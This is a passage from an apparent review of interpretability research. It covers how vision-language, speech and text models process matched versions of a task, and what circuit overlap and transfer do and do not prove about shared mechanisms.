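Another difficulty is that the similarity measure compares vectors only within the same layer. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image vectors with text vectors from many layers and found that image vectors in the earliest layers were most like text vectors from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. Image vectors may therefore carry usable meaning from the start but score poorly against early text vectors, which mostly represent the word itself. If so, the accuracy gains would still be real, but late alignment would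 be a less certain explanation for them.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, also question how much image vectors change. In a small experiment on the model PaliGemma, they copied image vectors from layers 2–4 into the last three layers, and the output barely changed. Doing the same with text vectors changed the output drastically. This is weak evidence that the image vectors stay the same, because the model may no longer be using them by the last layers.

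### What each picture adds

In all five tasks, the image version also adds work or information, and in some the text version removes part of the problem. The near-zero overlap at the data positions is therefore less informative than it would be if the two versions differed only in how the model receives the data.

- **Arithmetic** is the closest pair. The picture adds only reading the digits and the sign. Even so, when Qwen's accuracy falls from 99% to 68%, the score does not show whether the model misread the numbers or miscalculated.
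- **Counting** in text means finding repetitions of the same word. In a picture, the model has to recognise objects that look different from one another and separate them from their neighbours. Pixtral was better at this than at counting words, so the picture is not simply a harder version of the same task.
- **Spatial ordering** loses its spatial part in text. The text lists the colours from left to right, so the third object is just the third colour. With a picture, the model has to work out the order from where the objects are.
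- **Factual recall** from a photograph requires recognising a face or a building before retrieving a fact about it. The text supplies the name.
- **Sentiment** differs in the evidence available. A sentence may mention laughter outright, while a generated image adds faces, light and colours that the truncated sentence never mentions.

We would therefore expect different data components even if a model used one mechanism for everything after recognition. The study gives good evidence that processing at the data positions depends on the modality, but it can't show how much of that processing recognizes the input and how much solves the problem.

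### Separating reading from solving

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on existing text questions turned into images, which kept the words the same while changing the format. The choice of font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting lowered it the most. A gap between text and image accuracy measured with one font is therefore weak evidence about images of text in general.

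They also had the models transcribe the image and then, in a separate run, answer from the transcript. On school mathematics problems, InternVL3-8B scored 78% with text, 43% with images and 88% with its own transcripts, so it could evidently read the images well enough to solve most of the problems. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the loss to shorter written reasoning, since the models wrote 5 to 19 times less when given images. That explanation does not apply to Nikankin and colleagues' sums, where the prompt asked for a single number in both versions.

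Pictures of objects seem to cause a different problem. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in multiple-choice questions, such as "cards", with pictures of the things they name. All 42 models tested became less accurate, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

When Hua and colleagues kept the original words and added blank white images, accuracy stayed within one point of the text score, so longer inputs do not explain the accuracy lost with pictures. When they replaced each word with an image of the written word, the loss was much smaller than with pictures of objects. Most of the loss therefore comes from recognising what a picture shows. Some pictures may also be ambiguous, since people picked the intended concept only about 90% of the time.

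The best-known forerunner of this work is *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, each with one picture and at least one text version. Among the 2024 models tested, Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower with pictures than with text, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 lower and Gemini Pro 14.9 lower. The gap depends on which text version the picture is compared with. When GPT-4 Turbo had to say who had won a chess game, it was right 54% of the time from a picture of the board, 50% from a standard code for the final position, and 86% from a record of the moves, which contains the history of the game that the picture does not show. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports that giving newer models both the picture and the text brought little or no improvement over text alone.

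### Recalling facts from a photograph

Factual recall had the smallest gains from back-patching, and later work suggests why. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from, where these existed. They first asked each model to identify the person or thing in the image and discarded the question if the model failed. On the remaining questions, 11 of 14 models still answered fewer correctly from images than from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 19% from images, while its text-only original scored 30% from names. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% either way.

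With text, recall depended most on early layers at the position of the name and middle-to-late layers at the last position. With images, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL relied on both, but three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position. Simple classifiers could identify the pictured object from the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, but for the LLaVA models they became accurate only in the middle-to-late layers. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the LLaVA models recognise the object too late for the early layers to retrieve facts about it.

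This seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the data positions in the same Gemma model. The results probably differ because Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP blocks, while Nikankin and colleagues scored single heads and neurons. Different neurons in the same MLP block count as the same location in the first study but as no overlap in the second.

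If a text model retrieves facts at the position of the name, the data part of its circuit already contains some of the task computation. A failed swap of that part therefore can't be attributed to input-specific processing alone.

Venhoff and colleagues also tried to repair the LLaVA models on questions that the text-only original answered correctly but the LLaVA models did not. They copied the original's early MLP outputs for the name into the image run, at the positions where a gradient estimate predicted the most benefit. This fixed 35% of the errors. Inserting the same outputs at random positions fixed 16%, and back-patching fixed 13%. Late recognition may still be the cause of the errors, but moving late image vectors to earlier layers is not an effective fix in these models.

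Letting a model write out its reasoning often helps more with images than with text, perhaps because the model can write down the name before looking up the fact. Doing so raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 28% to 43%, and its text-only original from 30% to 35%.

Photographs can also make a question easier by hinting at the answer. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a French national team uniform, which suggests that the person wearing it speaks French. The two versions also differ because a text prompt normally contains no image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) removes this difference by adding a trivial image to the text version, which names the subject.

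### Representations that work across modalities

The swaps exchanged components, not values. Other researchers have moved values directly between text and pictures.

The study closest to the sentiment task is *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* by Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026). They averaged a model's activity over stories about an emotion to get a text vector, and over images expressing the same emotion to get an image vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

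They then added these vectors at the image positions while the model processed new photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, adding an image vector raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the others by 1.43 on average. Text vectors had similar effects in all three models tested, and random vectors of the same length had almost none. So a model can use an emotion vector from stories to interpret a face, even though that vector points in quite a different direction from the one for faces. As with function vectors in different question formats, two vectors with low similarity can still share a part that affects the answer.

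Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, did the same for the task itself. From text examples such as "Strawberry: sweet", they saved the residual stream vector at the last colon, in a layer chosen on separate data. They patched this task vector into a prompt containing only a picture of another food, to test whether the model would name the food's flavour. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks in their best model, Idefics2.

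| What the model received besides the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | 43% |
| Task vector from image examples | 31% |
| Task vector from text examples | 51% |
| Task vector from text examples in the text-only original | 52% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. With text examples in the prompt, the model often described the picture instead of doing the task, while the patched vector made it do the task. The last row shows that a vector from a model that had never processed an image could still direct how a picture was processed.

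Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give a less clear task vector because the model first has to recognise what they show. The vectors for the examples clustered by modality, while the task vectors clustered by task. This fits the circuit results, in which the two forms differ most at the data and least at the answer. But a task vector only specifies the task, so this clustering does not show that the model finds a strawberry's flavour in the same way from the word as from a photograph.

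### Speech against text

Speech avoids part of the mapping problem, because spoken words come in the same order as written ones. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) used this to compare factual recall from text and speech in SpiritLM, a model that accepts both, in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*. They turned written prompts into synthetic speech and used alignment software to find which stretch of sound corresponds to each word. They could then corrupt the subject of the sentence in either form and restore individual layers.

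Restoring early layers at the subject had a strong effect with text, as in text-only models, but with speech the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though still detectable around the subject. Modica and colleagues caution that alignment errors could partly explain this. They also corrupted the subject with random noise, which may not disturb sounds and written words equally.

Other speech models seem to convert speech into something close to text. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that the written form of each spoken word can be recovered from the intermediate layers of three models, although none was trained to transcribe speech. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether models depend on such an internal transcript by removing the directions in their activity that predict the text, which destroyed their performance.

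Billa also compared each speech model with a pipeline that transcribes the audio and passes the transcript to the same underlying language model. When the speech model Ultravox and its pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its pipeline less often, so not every speech model works like a transcriber followed by a text model.

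A model can represent speech and text similarly and still answer them differently. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four models the same questions as text and as speech. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 73% correctly from text and 60% from speech. Its text and speech representations were most alike in the middle layers, but its preference for the right answer diverged in the last six layers. Hsu and colleagues measured this divergence on questions that the model got right in only one form, so some difference near the output was inevitable. The result is still evidence against treating similar representations as proof of a shared mechanism. But *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that closer alignment went with a smaller accuracy gap across the models it studied, and that improving the alignment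 of individual words raised accuracy on speech.

These comparisons work only when the words alone determine the answer. On questions where stress, intonation or emotion can matter, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with speech than with text, partly because of how it formatted its answers. A transcript of such a question leaves out some of the evidence, so the recording and transcript are not a matched pair.

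## When are two versions of a task not really the same task?

A question about a recording and the same question about its transcript can have the same correct answer but give the model different evidence. Whether they are versions of one task depends on what has to match: the answers, the information or the method.

The questions "What is four times 25?" and "How many cents are four quarters worth?" both have the answer 100, and changing "four" to "six" in both makes both answers 150, so they share an input-output relation. But they give different information, because the first states the number 25 and the second requires the reader to know what a quarter is worth. They may also lead to different methods. An American might multiply to answer the first but answer the second by remembering that four quarters make a dollar.

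Researchers can guarantee that both versions of a task share an input-output relation by generating both prompts from the same underlying problem. They can try to give the same information in both forms, although a photograph or recording nearly always adds or omits something. They cannot choose the model's algorithm, so the experiment has to test whether it is the same in both forms.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose defining a task from the model instead, as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help someone predict where an intervention will work. For matched task pairs, however, it would rule out by definition that a model could solve one task in two ways, because if digits and words engaged different circuits, they would count as two tasks. A study of matched pairs therefore has to define the task by its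 answers, match the information in the two versions as closely as it can, and leave open which algorithm the model uses.

### Extra steps and missing operations

One version of a task often needs a step that the other does not. A model that reads "forty-four plus twenty-two" and has to answer "66" must convert words into digits. The components that do this reduce the overlap between the two versions' circuits and can make the digit circuit fail on words, even if both versions share an adder. Versions that use pictures can add similar steps, such as recognising a face or reading digits.

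A researcher can check for this by making the extra step a separate task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* includes tasks where the model solves expressions like 2\*1+3 in digits and in words, and others where it only converts the digits to words ("two times one plus three") or the words to digits. Solving and converting can start from the same expression, but only solving requires calculation. If the circuit for solving in digits resembles the circuit for converting digits to words more than it resembles the circuit for solving in words, that similarity comes mainly from the input.

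The reversed task can also suggest which components do the conversion. But leaving those components out of the comparison assumes pure insertion, which means that adding a step to a task doesn't change how the model does the other steps. That assumption could fail here, because the model may read "two times one" differently when it has to calculate the result.

A language can also lack an operation altogether, as Chinese lacks past-tense verb forms. Comparing English and Chinese circuits then mostly measures whether the operation is present, but the result can look like evidence that the model processes the two languages separately. A useful check is to compare cases within one language where only some require the operation, as with the English verb agreement that Gidi and colleagues studied.

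### Unequal difficulty

If a model solves one version easily and mostly guesses at the other, their circuits may differ because one produces right answers and the other produces wrong ones. GPT-2 small named the right person in about 99% of ordinary indirect-object prompts, but in 61% when Rai and colleagues added a third person. They warn that when a circuit does worse on a harder variant, the cause may be the added difficulty rather than a different mechanism.

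Part of the problem is that faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it becomes unstable when the model barely prefers the right answer. Suppose the baseline is 0 and a circuit's logit difference is 0.5 below the full model's. If the full model's logit difference is 5, faithfulness is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. If it is 0.5, the same shortfall gives a faithfulness of 0 / 0.5 = 0.

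Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores for individual prompts usually came from prompts on which the full model had almost no preference. In Rai and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 57% of one set of questions about two coloured boxes. Two random resamples of those questions could give faithfulness scores about 1.2 apart, and a circuit from another variant scored 2.49. Rai and colleagues excluded that comparison.

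Reporting both faithfulness and the raw gap between the circuit and the model would reveal such cases. Researchers can also choose versions of the task that the model solves equally well, or balance accuracy by sampling, as de Varda and colleagues did for sums.

### Unequal token counts and familiarity

"Forty-four" usually takes more tokens than 44, which gives a circuit search more places to find components and shifts the position of every later token. A circuit tied to particular positions could then fail on the longer version even if the model performs the same computation on both.

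One check is to lengthen a prompt without changing the problem. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* with phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", after which the verb has to agree with "guard". They found a small agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. Swapping the circuit's activations between the singular and plural versions had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The figure was 81% when they put a word such as "Apparently" at the start, which moves every later token, and 88% when they put two adjectives before "doctors". The circuit therefore does not depend on the subject's exact position or distance from the verb.

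Another precaution is to drop items whose two versions have different numbers of tokens, as De Varda and colleagues did with the plus and minus versions of sums. This keeps the positions aligned for patching, but it could remove different sums in different languages.

The two versions can also differ in how often they appear in training. A model's training data probably contains "2 + 2 = 4" far more often than "due più due fa quattro". The model might retrieve memorized answers to common sums in digits but calculate the answers in Italian, and the circuits would then differ for that reason. To check, researchers can use problems that are rare in both forms. If the training data is public, they can count how often each problem occurs and test whether the difference between circuits depends on frequency.

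Yao and colleagues ran a related check with 36 new verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run". The model's average preference for the correct form, measured in log-probability, fell from 3.48 to 2.19. They attribute the drop to the verbs being less common in that position. Swapping the circuit's activations still had 85% of the effect of changing the subject. So unfamiliar words can weaken a model's behaviour without changing the mechanism behind it.

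### Different answer words

Two versions of a task can require the same judgement but different words to express it. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text, either with a rating from 1 to 5 or with a label such as yes or no. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how the same content can lead to what looks like a different verdict.

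Feldhus and colleagues used the same texts to find one circuit for answers given as ratings and another for answers given as labels. When Gemma judged whether sentences were grammatical, three of the 17 attention heads they examined were in both circuits, nine were only in the rating circuit, and five were only in the label circuit. From these counts alone, it would seem that the model judges grammar in two largely separate ways.

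Their explanation is that a shared set of heads and MLP blocks makes the judgement, and the separate heads turn it into a number or a label. Setting the shared components' outputs to zero left the models unable to rate texts properly. In four of the five models, this damaged performance on factual questions no more than removing an equally large random set of components did. Some of those questions also had yes-or-no answers, so the shared components do more than produce the answer words.

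They also measured how much circuits change when only unimportant details of the prompt or data change. Rewording the instructions altered a circuit about as much as using a different half of the data. Renaming the labels for the parts of the prompt was the only change that reduced the overlap between circuits noticeably further. Baselines like these help show whether a difference between two formats is larger than a paraphrase would produce.

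Requiring the same answer words in both versions of a task removes one mismatch but can create another. When a sum is written once in digits and once in words, and the model must answer "66" to both, only the word version requires converting words to digits. Requiring "sixty-six" for the word version avoids the conversion, but then the answers differ. Running the word version with each answer format would show how much of the difference in results each choice causes.

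### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often drop problems that the model gets wrong. If they do this separately for each version, the remaining problems may no longer match. Suppose a model attempts the same 1,000 sums in digits and in words, and half of the sums need a carry. If the model gets more of the carry sums wrong in words, the word version will be left with fewer of them than the digit version.

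| | Correct in digits | Correct in words |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sums with a carry | 450 | 50 |
| 500 sums without a carry | 490 | 350 |
| Share of correct sums that need a carry | 48% | 12.5% |

A component that handles carries would matter for nearly half of the remaining digit problems but only an eighth of the word problems. After averaging, it might be in the digit circuit but not the word circuit, even if the model handles every carry the same way.

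Keeping only the sums that the model solves in both forms makes the two samples identical. But at most 50 of them would need a carry, so the results would apply mainly to easy sums. The researcher could instead sample equal numbers with and without a carry from each form, although the samples might still differ in a property nobody thought to balance. De Varda and colleagues' balanced test has this limitation, because they gave every format the same accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that each has the same kinds of sums.

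It is safer to report which problems the filter removed and to repeat the analysis without the filter. Basing attribution on the model's own answers makes the unfiltered analysis possible.

### How often variants of one task share a circuit

A model may use different mechanisms for the two tasks in even a carefully matched pair. Rai and colleagues tested how often this happens with 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared pairs of variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people or the order of the names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from the other variant in the pair.

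| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. However, 101 of the pairs come from the box task, so the overall rate reflects that task more than tasks in general. All nine pairs of sequence variants transferred both ways.

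In the most striking example, the box task, a prompt lists eight objects ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H …") and ends with a question such as "Box E contains the". The variants differ only in which object the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the eighth object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, while the circuit for the first object scored only 0.27 on them. (Rai and colleagues' main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own questions, but their full results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit did transfer to questions about the first object, scoring 1.22.

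Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because Qwen answered at least 96% of questions correctly at each of the three positions with reported accuracy. The result matters for matched task pairs because translation can change word order. If a translation moves the relevant word from the start of a list to the end, the circuit may change because of the position rather than the language.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in which each version's circuit failed on the other version as their strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of these pairs test the same change in three models, replacing names with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". On the letter prompts in GPT-2, the name circuit scored 0.56 and the letter circuit 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. All three models solve nearly every prompt of both kinds, so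 difficulty can't be the reason. But the change also replaces the answer words, so the circuits might differ mainly in how they produce a letter or a name.

Some of the other failures are slight. On Qwen's questions about the fourth object, the eighth-object circuit scored 0.92, which counts as a failure because the fourth-object circuit scored 0.98. On questions about the third object, the eighth-object circuit scored 0.96 and the third-object circuit scored 1.08. This also counts as a failure because 0.96 is the lower score, even though it is closer to the full model's behaviour. The allowance for sampling error covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation from running the circuit search on new data. There may therefore be fewer than seven separate mechanisms.

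The addition results are more encouraging for matched pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on prompts such as "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", compared with 0.97 for the circuit found on those questions. On the numeric prompts, the circuit found on the questions scored 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those prompts.

### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

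A researcher who pools different variants may never notice that the model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for an equal mixture of additions and box questions that seemed to explain both tasks, but it was essentially the two tasks' separate circuits merged. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

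This does not always happen. With a simpler attribution method, the mixed circuit's faithfulness was 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on the boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.70 before. The failed merger is detectable from the scores, but the successful one is not.

Their remedy is to sort the examples before searching for circuits.

1. For each prompt, they score every connection in the model.
2. They mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score, ignoring signs.
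3. They compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. They find a circuit for each group and test it on new prompts from the whole dataset.

If the network uses different mechanisms for different groups of prompts, each circuit should work on some kinds of prompt and fail on others. Circuits from randomly chosen groups show how much of this pattern could arise by chance.

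The method never put prompts from different tasks in the same group. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, it put almost all the prompts into groups dominated by one variant. But the resulting circuits were clearly divided in only four of those seven cases, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method's groups were not consistently better than chance at producing distinct circuits.

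For variants of a single task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the automatic rule produced too many groups. With a new dataset, researchers wouldn't know that number, and they would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. There is also no established way to assign a new prompt to a group.

Grouping examples by the components a model uses would probably separate sums written in digits from sums written in words, because the model reads them with different components, even if it adds them with the same ones. A researcher who finds this split has reason not to pool the two formats, but cannot tell from it whether the model adds them differently or only reads them differently.

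### Variants that share a mechanism

Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, which has just 18 neurons and one attention head, shows how widely one mechanism can apply. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, and eight neurons there raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs. The researchers found the circuit using only phrases like "The guard near the doctors".

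To test the circuit on other sentence structures, the researchers inserted its activations from one type of sentence into another type whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. Activations from phrases like "The guards that liked the doctor" had 97% of the effect of changing the subject in phrases like "The guard near the doctors". In the other direction, the figure was 78%. The model can therefore use values it computed for one type of sentence when it processes the other.

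The first clear exception was the simplest phrases ("The guard"), whose activations had only 53% to 59% of the full effect in longer phrases. The subject is the last word of these simple phrases, so the model doesn't have to carry its number across other words. The second was an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", which reduced the effect of a swap from 83% to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun. If so, the versions with and without the adverb could share the early part of the mechanism and differ in the final step.

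Wu and colleagues were more pessimistic about the same grammatical task. In GPT-2 small, their agreement templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and for indirect objects and number comparisons. They argue that because people can phrase a task in countless ways, a complete circuit for it may be impossible to find.

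The two results are compatible. The studies used different models. They also tested different things, since Wu and colleagues mainly compared which connections matter, while Yao and colleagues tested whether activations from one structure work in another. Low overlap in connections does not rule out compatible activations.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, offer a way to see which changes matter to a given model. They trace a separate circuit for each prompt, without a counterfactual. For each place where an attention head attends, they look for the signals without which it would not attend there. Each signal is one earlier component's output along one direction. They then group prompts whose circuits use similar signals.

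They applied this to indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, tracing only prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order, and wording made no clear difference within a group. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. A paraphrase can therefore be a good counterpart in one model and a poor one in another.

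In GPT-2, both prompt families rely on the same main name-mover head, but the head receives different information in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and the name-mover head uses that mark to find the answer. When the answer is the first name in the pair, this cue can't identify it, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Rai and colleagues' transfer test supports the view that the mechanisms partly differ. The circuit for prompts with the answer second worked almost as well on answer-first prompts as their own circuit did (0.55 compared with 0.59), but the reverse transfer failed (0.52 compared with 0.85).

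Franco and colleagues also gave mGPT the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The circuit for an English prompt was therefore more similar to the circuit for a translation with the names in the same order than to the circuit for an English prompt with the names reversed. If a translator changed the order, a researcher could mistake the effect of name order for a difference between languages.

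## What do overlap and difference between circuits actually prove?

In GPT-2 small, reversing the order of two names changes both the circuit and the signals that pass through it. After other changes to a prompt, a search can find a different circuit even though the model is doing the same thing. Two circuits can also share most of their components only because nearly every task needs those components, so a large overlap doesn't prove that the model is doing the same thing in both cases.

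### Different circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms by keeping a task fixed and changing only how common its words are. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word. The words are random, so grammar and meaning don't help.

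The researchers counted how often each word occurs in the public data used to train the Pythia models and grouped words into frequency bands. Rare words also tend to be longer and more often capitalised, which could affect the model independently of frequency. To control for this, they kept only lower-case words that are single tokens and gave every band the same number of words of each length. This left 703 words in each of four bands. A fifth condition mixed the four bands in proportion to how common the words are.

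For the counterfactual, they replaced the repeated five words with random words from the same band, so the model had nothing to copy. Their search method, ACDC, tries giving each connection its counterfactual value and removes the connection if the output barely changes. They ran it three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Across the five conditions, this produced 75 circuits.

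With only one circuit per band, there would have seemed to be plenty of evidence for separate mechanisms. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37. Circuits for rarer words were also bigger in the four larger models. In the largest, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Difficulty doesn't obviously explain these differences, since the four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band.

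Repeating the search changes the picture.

| Pythia model | Overlap between circuits, same band | Overlap between circuits, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | Circuit's accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

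In the largest model, two searches on the same frequency band gave circuits with an overlap of 0.39, so nearly all of the difference between bands would have appeared without any change in word frequency. The remaining difference is small but statistically reliable in all five models, so frequency does influence which connections the search keeps.

### Testing whether the differences matter

The last two columns of the table show that the circuits transfer almost completely. A circuit is only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others.

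That small advantage is statistically significant, so it could reflect a weak form of specialization. It disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the removed connections to zero instead of to counterfactual values, and it was not significant when they used averages. They conclude that the advantage comes from the choice of replacement values. The zero test supports this only weakly, because it reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, where any advantage would be hard to detect.

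Some connections were in the circuits for only one of the five conditions. These are the best candidates for a mechanism specific to rare or common words, but 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of the three searches, so most are noise from the search.

Another of their results is less convincing than it looks. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added "band-specific" connections, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose 75.6 points on the band the connections came from and 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. They define band-specific connections as those found in only one condition, but they seem to have added all the circuit's connections outside the common set, because the gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuit. Many of those connections belong to several bands, so high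 transfer between bands is unsurprising.

The shared core is better evidence. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The connections found in all five conditions kept 67% of the accuracy in the 160M model and only 14% in the 1.4B model.

Redundancy can explain why the two cores differ so much. Suppose the model can carry a signal along either of two routes, and each search keeps one at random. All five searches keep the same route with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so the strict core will usually contain neither route and fail. But one route must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the majority core always contains a working route. A researcher who looked only at the strict core would conclude that the conditions share very little.

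Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream vector at the last position of a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the patched model gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for patching across bands and within a band differed by no more than 0.4 points. However, these results are from the layer where patching worked best, which was between 81% and 96% of the way through these models. By then the vector probably contains the answer, so circuit transfer is the stronger evidence here.

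Results from small transformers that the researchers trained to follow two separate rules suggest that these tests can detect at least a large difference between circuits. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and accuracy fell to 58% when a circuit for one rule was tested on the other.

In the Pythia models, the prediction of a rare word settles about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for a common word. Two versions of a task can therefore differ in when the prediction settles without needing different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the structural differences between the circuits "phantom specialization". They did not test whether the models use different token positions, or different features within one component, so specialization at those finer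 levels remains possible.

### Keeping connections that the search rejected

Whether a circuit appears complete also depends on how a researcher tests it. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a looser source-level test also keeps every other connection that leaves the same components.

In the largest Pythia model, the strict core's accuracy was about 0.12 in the edge-level test and about 0.97 in the source-level test, a difference of 0.85. The same set of connections therefore looks almost useless in one test and almost complete in the other. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.22.

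A supposed shared core can pass a source-level test even if it lacks necessary connections. Researchers who select whole heads or neurons, as Nikankin and colleagues did for text and pictures, cannot tell whether those components pass information to each other in the same way in both forms of the task.

### Many valid circuits for one network

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. They could match word length in only three bands. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and in one model they overlapped more (0.69 compared with 0.63). The connections found in at least three of the five conditions kept, on average, 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy.

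Only the 410M model had an own-band advantage, of 1.9 points, that survived correction for testing five models. Rare words no longer led to larger circuits, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words transferred better than those for rare words. The lopsided transfer in the copying task therefore probably came from circuit size. This replication did not include activation exchanges, so its evidence is narrower.

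Circuits vary so much partly because a network can have more than one valid circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Méloux and others trained networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Méloux's team found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched a single network's internal values. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

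The Pythia results are consistent with this but don't distinguish between all the possible causes. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may be equally good, or the model may really use redundant routes. Testing the last possibility would require removing several circuits in a targeted way. Any redundant routes are probably not complete copies of one another, because removing a single circuit reduced accuracy on the copying task to at most 0.44%, even though every connection outside that circuit remained. The circuits seem more likely to share a necessary core, with some alternative routes around it, than to be independent.

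Low overlap alone is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms, as the redundancy between text and picture circuits already suggested.

### Shared components that every task needs

In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported that the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks share about 78% of their attention heads. One is the indirect-object task. The other lists objects of different colours, such as an orange textbook and a red puzzle, and asks for the colour of one. Li and Subramani argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that studies like this treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether unrelated tasks need the same components.

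Their own experiment covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. To test it, they set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on new prompts.

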